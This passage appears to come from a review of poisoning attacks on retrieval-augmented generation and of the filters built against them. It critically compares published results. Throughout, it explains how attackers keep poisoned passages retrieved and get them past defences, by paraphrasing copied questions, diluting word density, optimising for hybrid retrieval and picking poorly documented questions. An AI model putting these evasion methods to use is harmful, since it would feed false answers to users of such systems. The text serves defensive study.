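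The attacker needs open models of the same architecture family as the target's, but does not need to know the target's chunk size. If gradients for the reranker are unavailable, the attacker can query its scores instead. Black-box PoisonedRAG does not require such models, gradients or reranker scores.

CRCP succeeded on 87% to 94% of questions with chunks of 512 characters. It succeeded on 70% to 77% in its hardest setting, which combined 128-character chunks with late chunking. In late chunking, the encoder encodes the whole document before it is split, so each chunk's vector also reflects the surrounding text. Four defences lowered CRCP's success rate with GPT-4o on Natural Questions from 92% to between 69% and 84%.

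There are reasons to doubt the size of these effects. Nie and colleagues explain the older attacks' failure partly by how much of a document's similarity to the question its best chunk retains. For PoisonedRAG with 128-character chunks, they report a median of 32%. But black-box PoisonedRAG opens with a copy of the question, which usually fits in 128 characters, so the best chunk should match the question better than the whole document does. In the library example, the best chunk's similarity is 1.00 and the whole document's is 0.89, a ratio of 112%. The main comparison appears to have used 512-character chunks, since CRCP's results there match those it achieved at that size. A standard PoisonedRAG passage is only about 250 characters long and would fit whole in such a chunk, so splitting probably doesn't explain PoisonedRAG's fall to 13% in that comparison, unless the rebuilt passages were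 much longer than the originals.

The tests of CRCP's components also conflict. According to the text, the reranker term matters most and removing coherence lowers success by 19 points, but the table shows success falling from 92% to 56% without the reranker term and to 43% without coherence. In another test, cutting the reranker's weight to a quarter gave 45%, which is lower than the 56% from removing the term altogether.

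Confundo was trained to write passages that would withstand being split into chunks, and a reranker lowered its score by only ten points. In both preprints, passages written to stand alone can survive these steps, but the near-total collapse of PoisonedRAG that Nie and colleagues reported needs to be independently replicated.

### Adding word matching

BM25 is a standard formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight than common ones. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a long passage needs more matches than a short one to reach the same score.

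Hybrid retrieval combines BM25 with embeddings. One common way is to rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each question and take a weighted average:

score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × BM25 score

Suppose α is 0.5 and an attacker has tuned a passage to match the bridge question's vector without using its words. The passage scores 1.0 for its embedding and 0 for BM25, an average of 0.50. The true record might score 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.95, and the passage about the foundry 0.5 and 0.6, an average of 0.55. With k = 2, the tuned passage is not retrieved. If the attacker adds the question's words to it, raising its BM25 score to 1.0, it is retrieved again even if the change lowers its embedding score to 0.9, because its average is then 0.95.

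*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested a two-document attack with and without hybrid retrieval. One document carries the payload. The other, the "sleeper", discusses a legitimate subject in wording that brings it close to the first. A gradient search tunes both. The corpus held 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. With embeddings alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks (38%). With hybrid retrieval, they never reached the top five together, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. With 50 attempts, zero successes is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%.

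Thornton then had the attacker optimise for both parts of the retriever at once, choosing tokens that raised the embedding similarity and the overlap with the question's words. Both documents now reached the top five in all 25 attacks at every setting of α. The 20% to 44% that Thornton gives as the success of this joint attack refers to a stricter measure, which also requires the documents to stay out of the results for at least 70% of harmless questions. This table keeps the two measures apart:

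| Attack and retriever | Documents in corpus | Both retrieved | Both retrieved, and stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, embeddings only | 67,941 | 38% | 6% |
| Gradient attack, hybrid | 67,941 | 0% | 0% |
| Joint attack, hybrid | 2,000 | 100% | 20% to 44% |

By either measure, the joint attack did better against hybrid retrieval than the gradient attack did against embeddings alone. Hybrid retrieval may still help, since the joint attack faced a much smaller corpus with fewer competing documents, and Thornton did not run it against embeddings alone. But these results give little support to the claim that hybrid retrieval still "significantly raises the attack bar" for an attacker who plans for it.

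Thornton advises operators to use an α of 0.5 or less, which gives BM25 at least half the weight. But the joint attack was most successful in that range, succeeding 36% of the time at an α of 0.5 and 44% at 0.3, compared with 20% at 0.7. Giving BM25 more weight increases the influence of a score that an attacker can raise by copying words.

Counting an attack as successful only when both documents are retrieved may also overstate the defence's strength. The sleeper alone never led a model to produce harmful output, but Thornton did not test the payload document alone. With embeddings only, at least one of the two documents was retrieved in 72% of attacks. The paper does not give this figure for hybrid retrieval, so the payload may sometimes have reached the generator without the sleeper.

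On a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, hybrid retrieval did not stop even the plain gradient attack, and returned both of the attacker's documents in all 25 attempts. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also came up for nearly every harmless question tested. That would help an operator notice them, but would not protect the person who asked the target question. The attacker's documents were about computer security, and so small a sample of Wikipedia probably has few articles on that subject to compete with them.

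Thornton's attack is not typical of corpus poisoning, because black-box PoisonedRAG already puts the whole question before the payload, so its passages match the question in both words and meaning. Thornton added keywords to the two documents in 25 configurations, all of which failed, but did not test a passage that opens with the full question. The drop to 0% therefore applies to triggers that a gradient search tunes for embeddings alone.

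### Competing with many correct passages

If the corpus already has many passages that answer the target question correctly, poisoned passages may not reach the generator, or correct ones may outnumber them there. The preprint *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a large scale. Its RAG Security Bench covers 13 attacks and 7 defences on five question sets (the usual three plus SQuAD and BoolQ). Seven of the attacks try to make the system give a chosen false answer, and the other six try to make it refuse to answer.

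Each question set also has two expanded variants, one that adds 5 correct texts per target question and one that adds 30. Each added text begins with the question, as in PoisonedRAG. In the library example, the true record had the vector (0.8, 0.6) and scored 0.96. Putting the question in front changes the vector to (0.707, 0.707) and raises the score to 0.99, well above the poisoned passage's 0.89.

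The attacks planted five passages, the same number as the system retrieves. This table shows results for Natural Questions, with the attack success rate first and the share of retrieved passages that were poisoned in brackets.

| Attack | Original corpus | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% (96%) | 11% (48%) | 3% (19%) |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% (96%) | 15% (53%) | 5% (24%) |
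| Injected instruction, black-box | 94% (91%) | 16% (20%) | 8% (8%) |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% (86%) | 14% (7%) | 0% (0%) |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 88% (95%) | 50% (40%) | 20% (17%) |

With five correct texts added, PoisonedRAG's texts took up slightly more of the retrieved places than those of CorruptRAG's prose version, but the attack succeeded only about a fifth as often. The difference must come from how the generator treats the passages. PoisonedRAG's text simply states the wrong answer, so each correct text counts against it. CorruptRAG's text adds that the true answer is out of date, which applies to all the correct texts at once.

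The prose version also remained partly effective on other question sets. Its success rate fell from 96% to 66% and then 44% on MS MARCO, and from 99% to 47% and then 12% on HotpotQA. The results show that the prose version is the attack that stays effective, although the introduction to the benchmark says it is the template version. With five correct texts added to Natural Questions, the prose version's success rate ranged from 28% with a Claude model to 57% with a Gemini model. Attacks meant to cause refusals did worst, and none exceeded 13% on any expanded set.

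These results seem to contradict the DenialRAG tests, where adding clean passages made little difference. But the passages added in those tests came from lower down the ordinary search results and did not necessarily answer the question, whereas Zhang and colleagues added texts that stated the correct answer and ranked near the top.

Few real collections look like the expanded ones. An operator could write such texts for a few important questions, such as how long a company's refund period is, but not for every question an attacker might pick.

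The added texts also interfered with TrustRAG, a defence that groups retrieved passages by their embeddings and removes suspiciously similar ones. With 30 correct texts per question, it wrongly flagged 99% of the clean passages retrieved during the black-box PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, probably because texts that open with the same question have similar embeddings. The perplexity filter flagged almost no clean passages on the expanded sets, but it missed 99% of PoisonedRAG's malicious passages when five correct texts were added to BoolQ. Zhang and colleagues conclude that defences combining detection with changes to the prompt or system worked best, though they only partly reduced the attacks' success.

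### Conditional retrieval, conversations and agents

The benchmark also covers six designs that change when or how a system retrieves. On the original Natural Questions corpus, CorruptRAG's prose version succeeded on 63% to 89% of questions against five of them. These five include IRCoT, which alternates retrieval with steps of reasoning, and RQ-RAG, which rewrites the question before searching. The sixth, FLARE, retrieves only when the generator has low confidence in its next sentence. Against FLARE, none of the 13 attacks succeeded on more than 12% of questions.

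FLARE's resistance has a drawback, because a generator that skips retrieval ignores poisoned passages but also misses corrections and private documents. Selective retrieval also does not always protect a system. Adaptive-RAG uses the difficulty of the question to decide how much to retrieve, and the same attack succeeded against it 83% of the time.

Poison prepared for single questions succeeded less often in conversations, where a question may depend on earlier turns. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 44%, that of CorruptRAG's prose version from 88% to 48%, and that of the black-box injected instruction from 94% to 17%. Systems that answer questions about images gave no comparable protection, and an adapted version of black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 66% to 85% of those questions across six models.

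In tests on seven models, CorruptRAG's prose version succeeded 51% to 94% of the time against agents that consult a store of documents or past cases before acting. Zhang and colleagues stored the planted entries under the target question's own embedding, which almost guarantees that the agent retrieves them. The result therefore measures how often agents follow planted entries after retrieving them, but not how hard it is to get agents to retrieve them.

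The benchmark leaves out systems that search the live web, where an attacker competes with pages the search engine already ranks, unless the attacker plants text in a discussion thread that already ranks highly. The Fudan team's experiment suggests that competition may matter on the web too, since its posts about an invented concept did better than its posts about the future of programmers, a much-discussed topic.

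Search agents can also run several queries and compare what they find, which should help when accurate pages exist. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, however, this did not reliably protect research agents from a single fabricated dataset.

### Whether the threat is overstated

There is a strong case that laboratory results overstate the threat from existing attacks reused without changes. PoisonedRAG would probably succeed much less than 97% of the time against a pipeline with a reranker or on a well-documented question. Five correct texts per question reduced its success more than most detectors did, and adding them required no knowledge of the attack.

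These failures are weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do. None of the older attacks was optimised against chunking, reranking, BM25 or competition from many correct texts. The two attempts to add the missing terms to the objective, CRCP and the joint attack, both recovered the lost success without a new kind of search. Their evidence is weak in places, but the mechanism is simple. Each added step ranks text by relevance, and an attacker can make a false passage as relevant as a true one.

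An attacker cannot easily remove the true evidence. CorruptRAG's prose version succeeds much less often when correct texts are plentiful, and nobody has yet published an attack tuned for that condition. The attacker's easiest response is to choose a different question. A question about a company's rarely read policy page or a newly invented product may have one correct passage or none, which leaves a long pipeline little to rank above the poisoned text.

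## Structural filters and attackers who paraphrase

When no true passage can outrank the poison, an operator can still try to recognise the poison by its structure. The preprint *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports that PoisonedRAG's released code puts a copy of the target question in front of every poisoned passage. A structural filter checks documents for such patterns. It needs no knowledge of the subject and can run in milliseconds, but it fails if an attacker can change the structure without weakening the attack.

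### An overlap filter worked by hand

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. It ranges from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts with the same set of words. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *TRIS*, compare the question with the first 20 words of each retrieved document and discard the document if the score exceeds 0.8.

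Suppose the library's visitor asks, "In which year did the iron bridge open?" One poisoned passage repeats the question and continues, "The mayor cut the ribbon in 1921 before a large crowd from", where the 20 words end. Another begins, "When did people first cross the town's iron bridge?" and continues with the same sentence, so its 20 words end at "crowd".

| Opening of the passage | Shared words / all distinct words | Jaccard | Question's word pairs found in the opening |
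|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 8 / 17 | 0.47 | 7 of 7 (1.00) |
| Rewords the question | 5 / 21 | 0.24 | 1 of 7 (0.14) |

Even the copied question scores only 0.47, because the nine other distinct words in the opening lower the score. If all 20 words of an opening were different, the question would have to contain 16 of them to reach 0.8, and few people type questions that long. The filter also measures overlap in pairs and triples of neighbouring words. The paper gives no formula for this, so the last column assumes the simplest one, the share of the question's pairs that also appear in the opening. On that measure, the filter removes the copy and keeps the reworded version.

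Munir and colleagues report Jaccard scores above 0.9 for passages that open with one copy of a question. The filter they describe could not produce scores that high for a question of ordinary length, so their software may compare the question with a shorter stretch of text. The reworded opening would still fall far below the threshold. If the filter read only the first sentence of that opening, the score would be 0.31.

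### The three filters in TRIS

TRIS, short for Tri-Layer Retrieval Integrity Sieve, sits between the retriever and the generator. It combines the overlap filter with two other checks:

1. **Clustering.** A second encoder, MiniLM, embeds the retrieved documents again, and k-means sorts them into three groups. TRIS keeps the largest group, or everything if no group is clearly the largest. The reasoning is that a passage tuned to one encoder should lose its advantage in another.
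2. **Overlap.** TRIS discards documents whose opening is too close to the question.
3. **Model check.** A language model answers the question from memory, then summarises what each document claims and compares the claim with its own answer. It discards a document only for a strong contradiction with no sign of a legitimate update. If the model is unsure, or the call to it fails, the document stays.

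By default, the model check runs only when the other two filters disagree. Its exception for updates may be a weakness, since CorruptRAG presents its false answer as an update. Munir and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG and variations on it.

In the main test they planted five passages per question, retrieved 50 with Contriever, and generated answers with GPT-3.5-turbo. They used 100 questions from each of the three usual test sets. The default version of TRIS reduced the attack success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. Clean accuracy under attack rose from 33% to 74% on Natural Questions, close to the 76% without poison. On HotpotQA it rose from 13% to 58%, well below the 74% without poison.

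Switching the filters on and off shows which of them did the work. These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions:

| Filters in use | Black-box poison | White-box poison (HotFlip) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% |
| Overlap | 4% | about 71% |
| Model check | 68% | about 71% |
| Clustering and overlap | 3% | 53% |
| Clustering and model check | 11% | 27.8% |
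| Overlap and model check | 3% | 68% |
| All three | 9% | 27.8% |

The overlap filter alone provides nearly all of the defence against black-box poison, and adding clustering improves the result by one point. The filter does almost nothing against HotFlip, because the gradient search replaces the question's words with other tokens and leaves little to match. Clustering and the model check together reduce white-box attack success to 27.8%, measured on 90 questions from nine of the ten planned runs.

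Some entries are hard to explain. The model check judges each document separately, so it should not need clustering first, yet on its own it had no effect on black-box poison. Its running times also range from 0.15 seconds per question alongside the overlap filter to 15 seconds with all three filters on. Failed calls could explain both results, since the check keeps every document whose call fails, but Munir and colleagues do not say that calls failed in those rows.

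More filtering also made some results worse. Adding the model check to the clustering and overlap filters raised black-box attack success from 3% to 9% on Natural Questions and from 12% to 31% on HotpotQA. Munir and colleagues attribute this to the check discarding clean passages that differed from the wording the model predicted.

### The role of wide retrieval

Retrieving 50 passages is itself a form of protection. With one planted passage per question and no defence, the attack failed in all 100 attempts. One-passage PoisonedRAG succeeded on more than half of the queries in tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, where the generator received far fewer clean passages alongside the planted one.

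When Munir and colleagues retrieved only five passages, TRIS failed. The attack succeeded on 93% of questions with three groups and 85% with five, and accuracy fell to 9% and 17% respectively. With ten or more passages, the attack succeeded on 3% to 4% of questions. They attribute the failure to k-means being unreliable with so few documents. It may matter as much that five planted passages can fill all five places, leaving no clean passage to keep. When the filters reject everything, TRIS is designed to log a warning and pass on the unfiltered set. Five is also the default in PoisonedRAG and in many of the tests that followed it, so an operator with that setting would need to retrieve more passages before using TRIS.

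Munir and colleagues also planted up to 20 passages per question, and the attack success rate stayed at 4%, or one of the 25 questions tested. The corpus was a subset of Wikipedia. Without any poison, the retriever found relevant evidence in the top five for only 18% of questions. The attack success rate could be higher or lower on a full corpus.

### When the attacker rewords the question

Munir and colleagues paraphrased the copied question at the front of each passage to simulate an attacker who knows about the filters but not their settings. They left tests of better-informed attackers to future work.

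Rewording barely reduced retrieval of the planted passages. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.97 of the 5 planted passages still reached the top 50, compared with 5.00 for exact copies, and on HotpotQA all five did. Reaching the top 50 is easier than reaching the top five, so this test alone does not show that paraphrases rank as well as copies. AuthChain's high retrieval rate without a copied question is some evidence that paraphrases can also reach higher ranks.

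The overlap filter removed an average of 0.01 documents per question on Natural Questions and 0.15 on HotpotQA. Clustering did the rest of the filtering in the default version, and attack success was 32% on Natural Questions and 44% on HotpotQA, compared with 45% and 77% with no defence. On Natural Questions, clustering removed about 17 documents per question. Judging by the number of planted passages that survived, it removed about half of the poison and about a third of the clean documents. A detector with those removal rates would be of little use to an operator who retrieves only a few passages.

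Running the model check on every question lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%. With 100 questions, a difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The check added 16 to 19 seconds per question, while the rest of the pipeline took about a third of a second.

The model check can work only when the model already knows the answer. For ten questions about events after its training, it abstained every time. It discarded none of the 50 clean documents, and the other two filters removed all 30 planted ones. Munir and colleagues present abstaining as a safe way to fail. It is safe for clean documents, but an attacker who rewords the question and targets a recent event or a company's private records would face only the clustering step.

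A harsher test placed the planted passages at the top of the context, regardless of their retrieval rank. It used 30 questions from Natural Questions, so each question accounts for 3.3 percentage points.

| Attack | No defence | Clustering and overlap | All three filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question copied | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Payloads varied | 67% | 10% | 10% |
| Question reworded | 67% | 57% | 40% |
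| Both changes | 70% | 50% | 33% |

Varying the payloads did not help the attacker, because the overlap filter checks only the opening. Rewording the question undid most of the defence's effect. The model check recovered part of the loss, but the difference between 57% and 40% is only five questions.

Munir and colleagues also tested whether it helps to use a second encoder that is independent of the retriever's. They replaced MiniLM with Contriever, the retriever's own encoder, and changed nothing else. Against reworded questions, the attack success rate was 33% with Contriever and 32% with MiniLM on Natural Questions, and 53% and 44% on HotpotQA. Neither difference was statistically significant with 100 questions per set, and they report this as a negative result. Using an independent encoder therefore has no demonstrated benefit, although the HotpotQA result is too imprecise to rule out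 a modest one.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded on HotpotQA in the main test used passages written in the style of the genuine Wikipedia article, with only the answer changed. These passages did not repeat the question, their embeddings from the second encoder lay among those of the clean passages, and their answers were plausible to the model.

### RAGuard

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGuard, a retrieval filter that involves no trained classifier. At least two other works use the same name, one of them for the detector Qian tested, which does involve a trained classifier.

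RAGuard first retrieves three times as many passages as the generator needs, 15 instead of 5, to bring in more clean ones. It splits each passage into two halves and uses GPT-2 to compute the logarithm of each half's perplexity. It then removes the passage if any of these values is extreme:

- the difference between the two halves
- the higher of the two
- the passage's similarity to the question

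The limits come from 1,000 texts sampled from the corpus. A difference counts as extreme if it lies in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the sample, while each of the other values counts as extreme only if it lies in the highest 2.5%. The five best remaining passages go to the generator.

Splitting the passage in half addresses the averaging problem described earlier, where ten garbled tokens in a passage of 100 stayed just under the perplexity threshold. If all ten fall in the first half, that half has a perplexity of about 83 and the second has 25. Both the higher value and the gap between the halves point to the garbled trigger. In a black-box passage, the join between a copied question and the payload may produce a smaller gap.

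The similarity test is harder to follow. A retriever returns the passages in the corpus that are most similar to the question, so nearly all of them would exceed a limit taken from random texts. Applied literally, the rule would remove nearly all of them. The low false-positive rates in the paper imply that the software sets this limit in some other way, which an operator would need to know to reproduce the filter.

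Cheng and colleagues used the same 100 target questions per dataset as PoisonedRAG. Against the PoisonedRAG attack, RAGuard missed 3.8% of the poisoned passages on Natural Questions, 7.6% on MS MARCO and 5.9% on HotpotQA. Its false-positive rates were 2.8%, 3.9% and 9.9%, in the same order.

These figures do not fit the paper's tests of partial versions of the filter. The filter removes any passage that fails at least one test, so adding a test cannot lower the false-positive rate. Yet the similarity and difference tests together flagged 40% of clean passages on Natural Questions, while the full filter flagged only 2.8%. On MS MARCO, the perplexity tests alone missed 35.0% of the poison and the similarity test alone missed 79.8%. At least 14.8% must have passed both, which is almost twice the miss rate reported for the full filter. The partial versions may have used different limits, but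 the paper does not mention any.

The paper also offers a theorem on accuracy. If x is the share of poison in the corpus multiplied by the filter's miss rate, and x is below one half, the share of correct answers is at least

1 − exp(−ck), where c = (1/3) × (1/2 − x)² × x

This guarantees very little. The value of c is largest when x is 1/6, and with k = 5 the bound is then about 3%. The theorem also uses poison's share of the whole corpus, which is tiny, rather than its share of the retrieved passages, which the attacker tries to raise.

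Two further tests are meant to show that RAGuard resists an attacker who knows about it. In one, GPT-4 wrote the poisoned texts, and in the other, people rewrote them by hand to look like clean ones. These are the miss rates:

| Poisoned text | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 3.8% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Rewritten by people | 1.7% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

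The human rewrites were easier to catch than the originals, so the writers' changes did not help against the features RAGuard uses. The GPT-4 prompt printed in the paper contains only a request for texts that lead a model to the wanted answer. It does not mention the filter, and it includes no instruction to keep perplexity even across the two halves or to avoid staying too close to the question. These tests show that RAGuard can detect reworded poison, but not that it can detect poison written to evade it. The results would be more convincing if the paper reported whether the rewritten passages still opened with the question. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from PoisonedRAG's passages, the miss rate of their re-implementation of RAGuard rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

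### FilterRAG

*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) presents FilterRAG, which checks the whole passage rather than its opening. It relies on the observation that a short text written to match one question and promote one answer contains a high proportion of words from both.

A small language model first answers the question from one retrieved passage. The filter then counts how often words from the question or this answer occur in the passage, including near-synonyms, and computes

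density = occurrences of matching words / number of different words in the passage

The filter discards a passage if its density is 0.2 or more. Suppose a poisoned passage about the bridge has 25 different words, and matching words occur 12 times. Its density is 0.48, so the filter removes it. A page of local history with the same 12 matches among 100 different words scores 0.12 and stays. However, a true record that reads only "The iron bridge opened in 1887" scores 1.00, because every word matches, so the filter removes it too. Density is high for short, direct answers, whether they are true or false.

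Edemacu and colleagues gave the filter four passages per question, two poisoned and two clean, and gave the generator at most two of the passages the filter kept. With GPT-3.5, FilterRAG reduced the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 94% to 8.2% on HotpotQA, from 82% to 9% on MS MARCO and from 88% to 3% on Natural Questions. These rates are close to the 8%, 6% and 1% measured without poison. Accuracy was 3 to 8 points below that of the clean system. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, adds perplexity and other measures and trains a classifier on them. It lost less accuracy, at most two points with GPT-3.5.

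The fixed mix of two poisoned and two clean passages always leaves the filter enough clean text to pass on, but in a real attack every retrieved passage may be poisoned.

The results are also sensitive to the threshold. On MS MARCO with GPT-4, raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the attack's success from 9% to 20%, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 84% to 62%. Many poisoned passages must therefore lie only slightly above the threshold. An attacker could lower the density by adding unrelated words. Forty new words would lower the example passage's density from 12/25 to 12/65, or 0.18. The longer passage might rank lower in retrieval, and Edemacu and colleagues did not test this trade-off.

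They did vary how strictly the filter matches words. When it accepted only exact matches, attack success on MS MARCO rose to 26%, and they point out that an attacker could evade such a filter with synonyms. Looser matching reduced attack success to 9%, but loosening it further removed so many clean passages that accuracy fell to 50%. The poisoned passages stayed the same throughout, so these results show how the filter handles ordinary variation in wording, not an attacker who chooses words to avoid it. The preprint *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that nobody has tested FilterRAG against an attacker who adapts to the property it measures.

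### Features an attacker can drop

A poisoned passage can meet both the retrieval condition and the generation condition without copying the question. Copying the question is a convenient way to get a passage retrieved, but a paraphrase works nearly as well. Attackers who know that a filter looks for the copy can leave it out and keep the rest of the attack. Mohanty and colleagues found the same weakness in their own defence. When they removed the question and changed the titles, their first filter missed all 500 poisoned documents.

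Looking only for features that the attacker cannot drop is a poor way to separate poison from honest text, because good passages are also relevant to the question and answer it clearly. A filter that removed every passage with these features would also remove the true record of the bridge's opening. The features that do separate poison well are often ones the attacker can drop.

Between these extremes are features that an attacker can drop only by weakening the attack. For example, deleting the question from PoisonedRAG's passages without replacing it halved their share of retrieved places on Natural Questions. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports that synonym swaps and paraphrasing did not get past its defence, RAGDefender. The paper suggests that poisoned passages must keep certain key terms to stay similar in meaning to the question. If this is right, a detector that looks for terms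 shared by several planted passages is harder to evade than one that looks for a copied sentence. The argument against optional features therefore applies fully to the overlap filter but less clearly to FilterRAG or RAGuard, because nobody has measured how much success an attacker would lose by avoiding the features these two defences use.

The case for keeping an overlap filter is that it adds little delay and many attackers may not adapt to it. In TRIS, the filter added about 8 milliseconds per question and stopped nearly all of the black-box attack as published. Someone who downloads PoisonedRAG's code and runs it unchanged will produce passages that the filter catches, so the filter at least forces attackers to do some extra work. The preprint *InceptionRAG* (2026) warns that defenders can easily block a fixed string once they know it, so its own attack varies the string each time.

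Paraphrasing the question takes an attacker little work, since any language model can do it. The documented cases of planted text also don't suggest that copied research code is the usual threat. Those cases involved ordinary web pages, which an overlap filter would catch only if they happened to open with the user's question.

Honest pages sometimes open with the question they answer. Help centres, for example, often print a customer's question as a heading and answer it underneath. Kumar and Sahaym tested a reference rule that checks little except whether a passage contains the question. It flagged 2.5% of clean passages from Natural Questions but 29.8% of those in a collection of financial texts. False positives would also affect an operator who tries to crowd out poison by adding correct answers in the format that Zhang, Xin and colleagues used, in which each text begins with the question.

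## Comparing retrieved documents with each other and with the model's memory

Some defences compare the retrieved passages with each other, or with what the generator learned in training, instead of checking each passage only for what it contains. They do not have to rely on a particular phrase, such as a copied question, that an attacker could leave out. But each comparison depends on an assumption that the operator usually cannot check.

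### Four comparisons and their assumptions

Suppose the library's retriever returns five passages about the iron bridge, three giving 1887 and two giving 1921. A majority rule picks 1887. If the attacker plants one more passage that displaces a true one, the rule picks 1921.

| Method | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Removes passages that are unusually similar to each other | Planted passages resemble each other more than honest ones do |
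| Preferring agreement | Favours passages that support each other | Poison is a minority of the retrieved passages |
| Polling several models | Takes the answer that most models give | Poison does not mislead most of the models at once |
| Checking against memory | Discards passages that contradict what the model already believes | The model knows the answer |

When three retrieved passages nearly match, an agreement rule counts them as confirming each other, while a clustering rule treats them as probably written by one author. Either rule can be wrong, because attackers and honest sources both produce similar passages. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, for example, TrustRAG flagged correct texts that repeated each other.

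The assumption that poisoned passages are a minority must hold for the retrieved passages, not just the corpus. In PoisonedRAG, the poisoned passages were a tiny share of the corpus but nearly all of the passages retrieved. Retrieving more passages lowers the poisoned share, but the attacker can raise it again by planting more.

Checking retrieved passages against the model's memory does not depend on what fraction of them is poisoned. A model that has memorised the bridge's opening date can reject all five retrieved passages if all five are false. However, operators often add retrieval because the model has not memorised the answer.

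### TrustRAG

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, combine clustering with a memory check:

1. K-means splits the embeddings of the retrieved passages into two groups. A very tight group is suspicious.
2. A second measure, ROUGE-L, compares wording by finding the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. TrustRAG spares a group whose texts share little wording, since it may contain one poisoned passage and several clean ones.
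3. The generator writes up to 50 words on what it already knows about the question, or states that it does not know.
4. The generator merges this text with the remaining passages, leaving out any that are irrelevant, conflict with the rest or try to dictate an answer.
5. The generator gives a final answer, choosing between the merged information and its own knowledge.

This requires three model calls and takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG. The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B when the system retrieves five passages.

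| Planted passages | No defence | Grouping only (steps 1 and 2) | All of TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Grouping works well against two or more planted passages but poorly against one, which has no near-copies to be grouped with. Its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed poison and false alarms, was about 85 with two planted passages and 3 with one. Most of the defence against the one-passage attacks described earlier therefore comes from the later steps.

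Those steps benefit from questions that the model can already answer. Without documents, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B each answered 70% of the Natural Questions set correctly. With TrustRAG, Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 69% without an attack and 63% to 67% under attack, so its results cannot show whether TrustRAG found the good passages or ignored all of them. HotpotQA gives better evidence that TrustRAG uses the passages. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 57% there without documents but 75% with TrustRAG and five planted passages, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the result.

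Leaving out the copied question does not defeat TrustRAG, since the main tests already used planted passages without it. Zhou and colleagues also varied the prompts used to write the planted passages, so that they differed in meaning, logic and style. With five such passages on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 1% for the original passages. The rate is still low, but the generator, Mistral-Nemo-12B, could answer most of the questions from memory.

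### Questions the model cannot answer from memory

Jung and colleagues, whose CamoDocs attack spreads out the embeddings of planted passages, also measured what TrustRAG costs when nobody is attacking. They used NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional content that its creators released in encrypted form to keep it out of training data. A model has to find the answers in the retrieved documents. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B without an attack:

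| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with retrieval, no defence | 29.13% | 49.10% |
| Accuracy with TrustRAG | 5.79% | 43.70% |
| Accuracy without retrieval | 3.28% | 37.20% |
| Retrieved passages that TrustRAG removed | 91.48% | 12.78% |

Retrieval raised accuracy on NeoQA by about 26 points, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained with TrustRAG. On HotpotQA, 6.5 of the 12 points gained from retrieval remained. The HotpotQA drop from 49.10% to 43.70% looks small mainly because the model could answer many of the questions without documents.

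Jung and colleagues varied the clustering's similarity threshold from 0.10 to 0.99, but accuracy on NeoQA stayed low, between 4.32% and 12.62%. At the highest setting, hardly any group should be similar enough to remove, so the memory steps probably cause much of the loss as well. In those steps, a model compares the passages with its own knowledge, but it has no knowledge of what NeoQA covers.

Zhou and colleagues had found no such loss of accuracy on the older test sets. With the same generator and no attack, TrustRAG raised accuracy from 71% to 82% on Natural Questions and from 71% to 74% on HotpotQA. Jung and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions per set and used a language model to judge the answers, so differences in questions and scoring may explain part of the disagreement on HotpotQA. Both older sets are less demanding than NeoQA because the model can answer many of their questions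 without retrieved documents.

Under the CamoDocs attack, accuracy with TrustRAG on NeoQA was 9.08%, and the attack succeeded on 23.25% of questions. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 33.80% and the attack succeeded on 29.10% of questions. The model answered HotpotQA more accurately without retrieval, at 37.20%.

A memory check can avoid this loss by abstaining when the model's confidence is low, as the one in TRIS does, but then it gives no protection on those questions. Memory checks are more useful for an assistant that answers general-knowledge questions from the open web, because many of the answers are in the model's memory.

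### RAGDefender

RAGDefender, the defence in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, doesn't use the memory check or make extra calls to a language model. It first estimates how many retrieved passages are poisoned, then decides which ones to remove.

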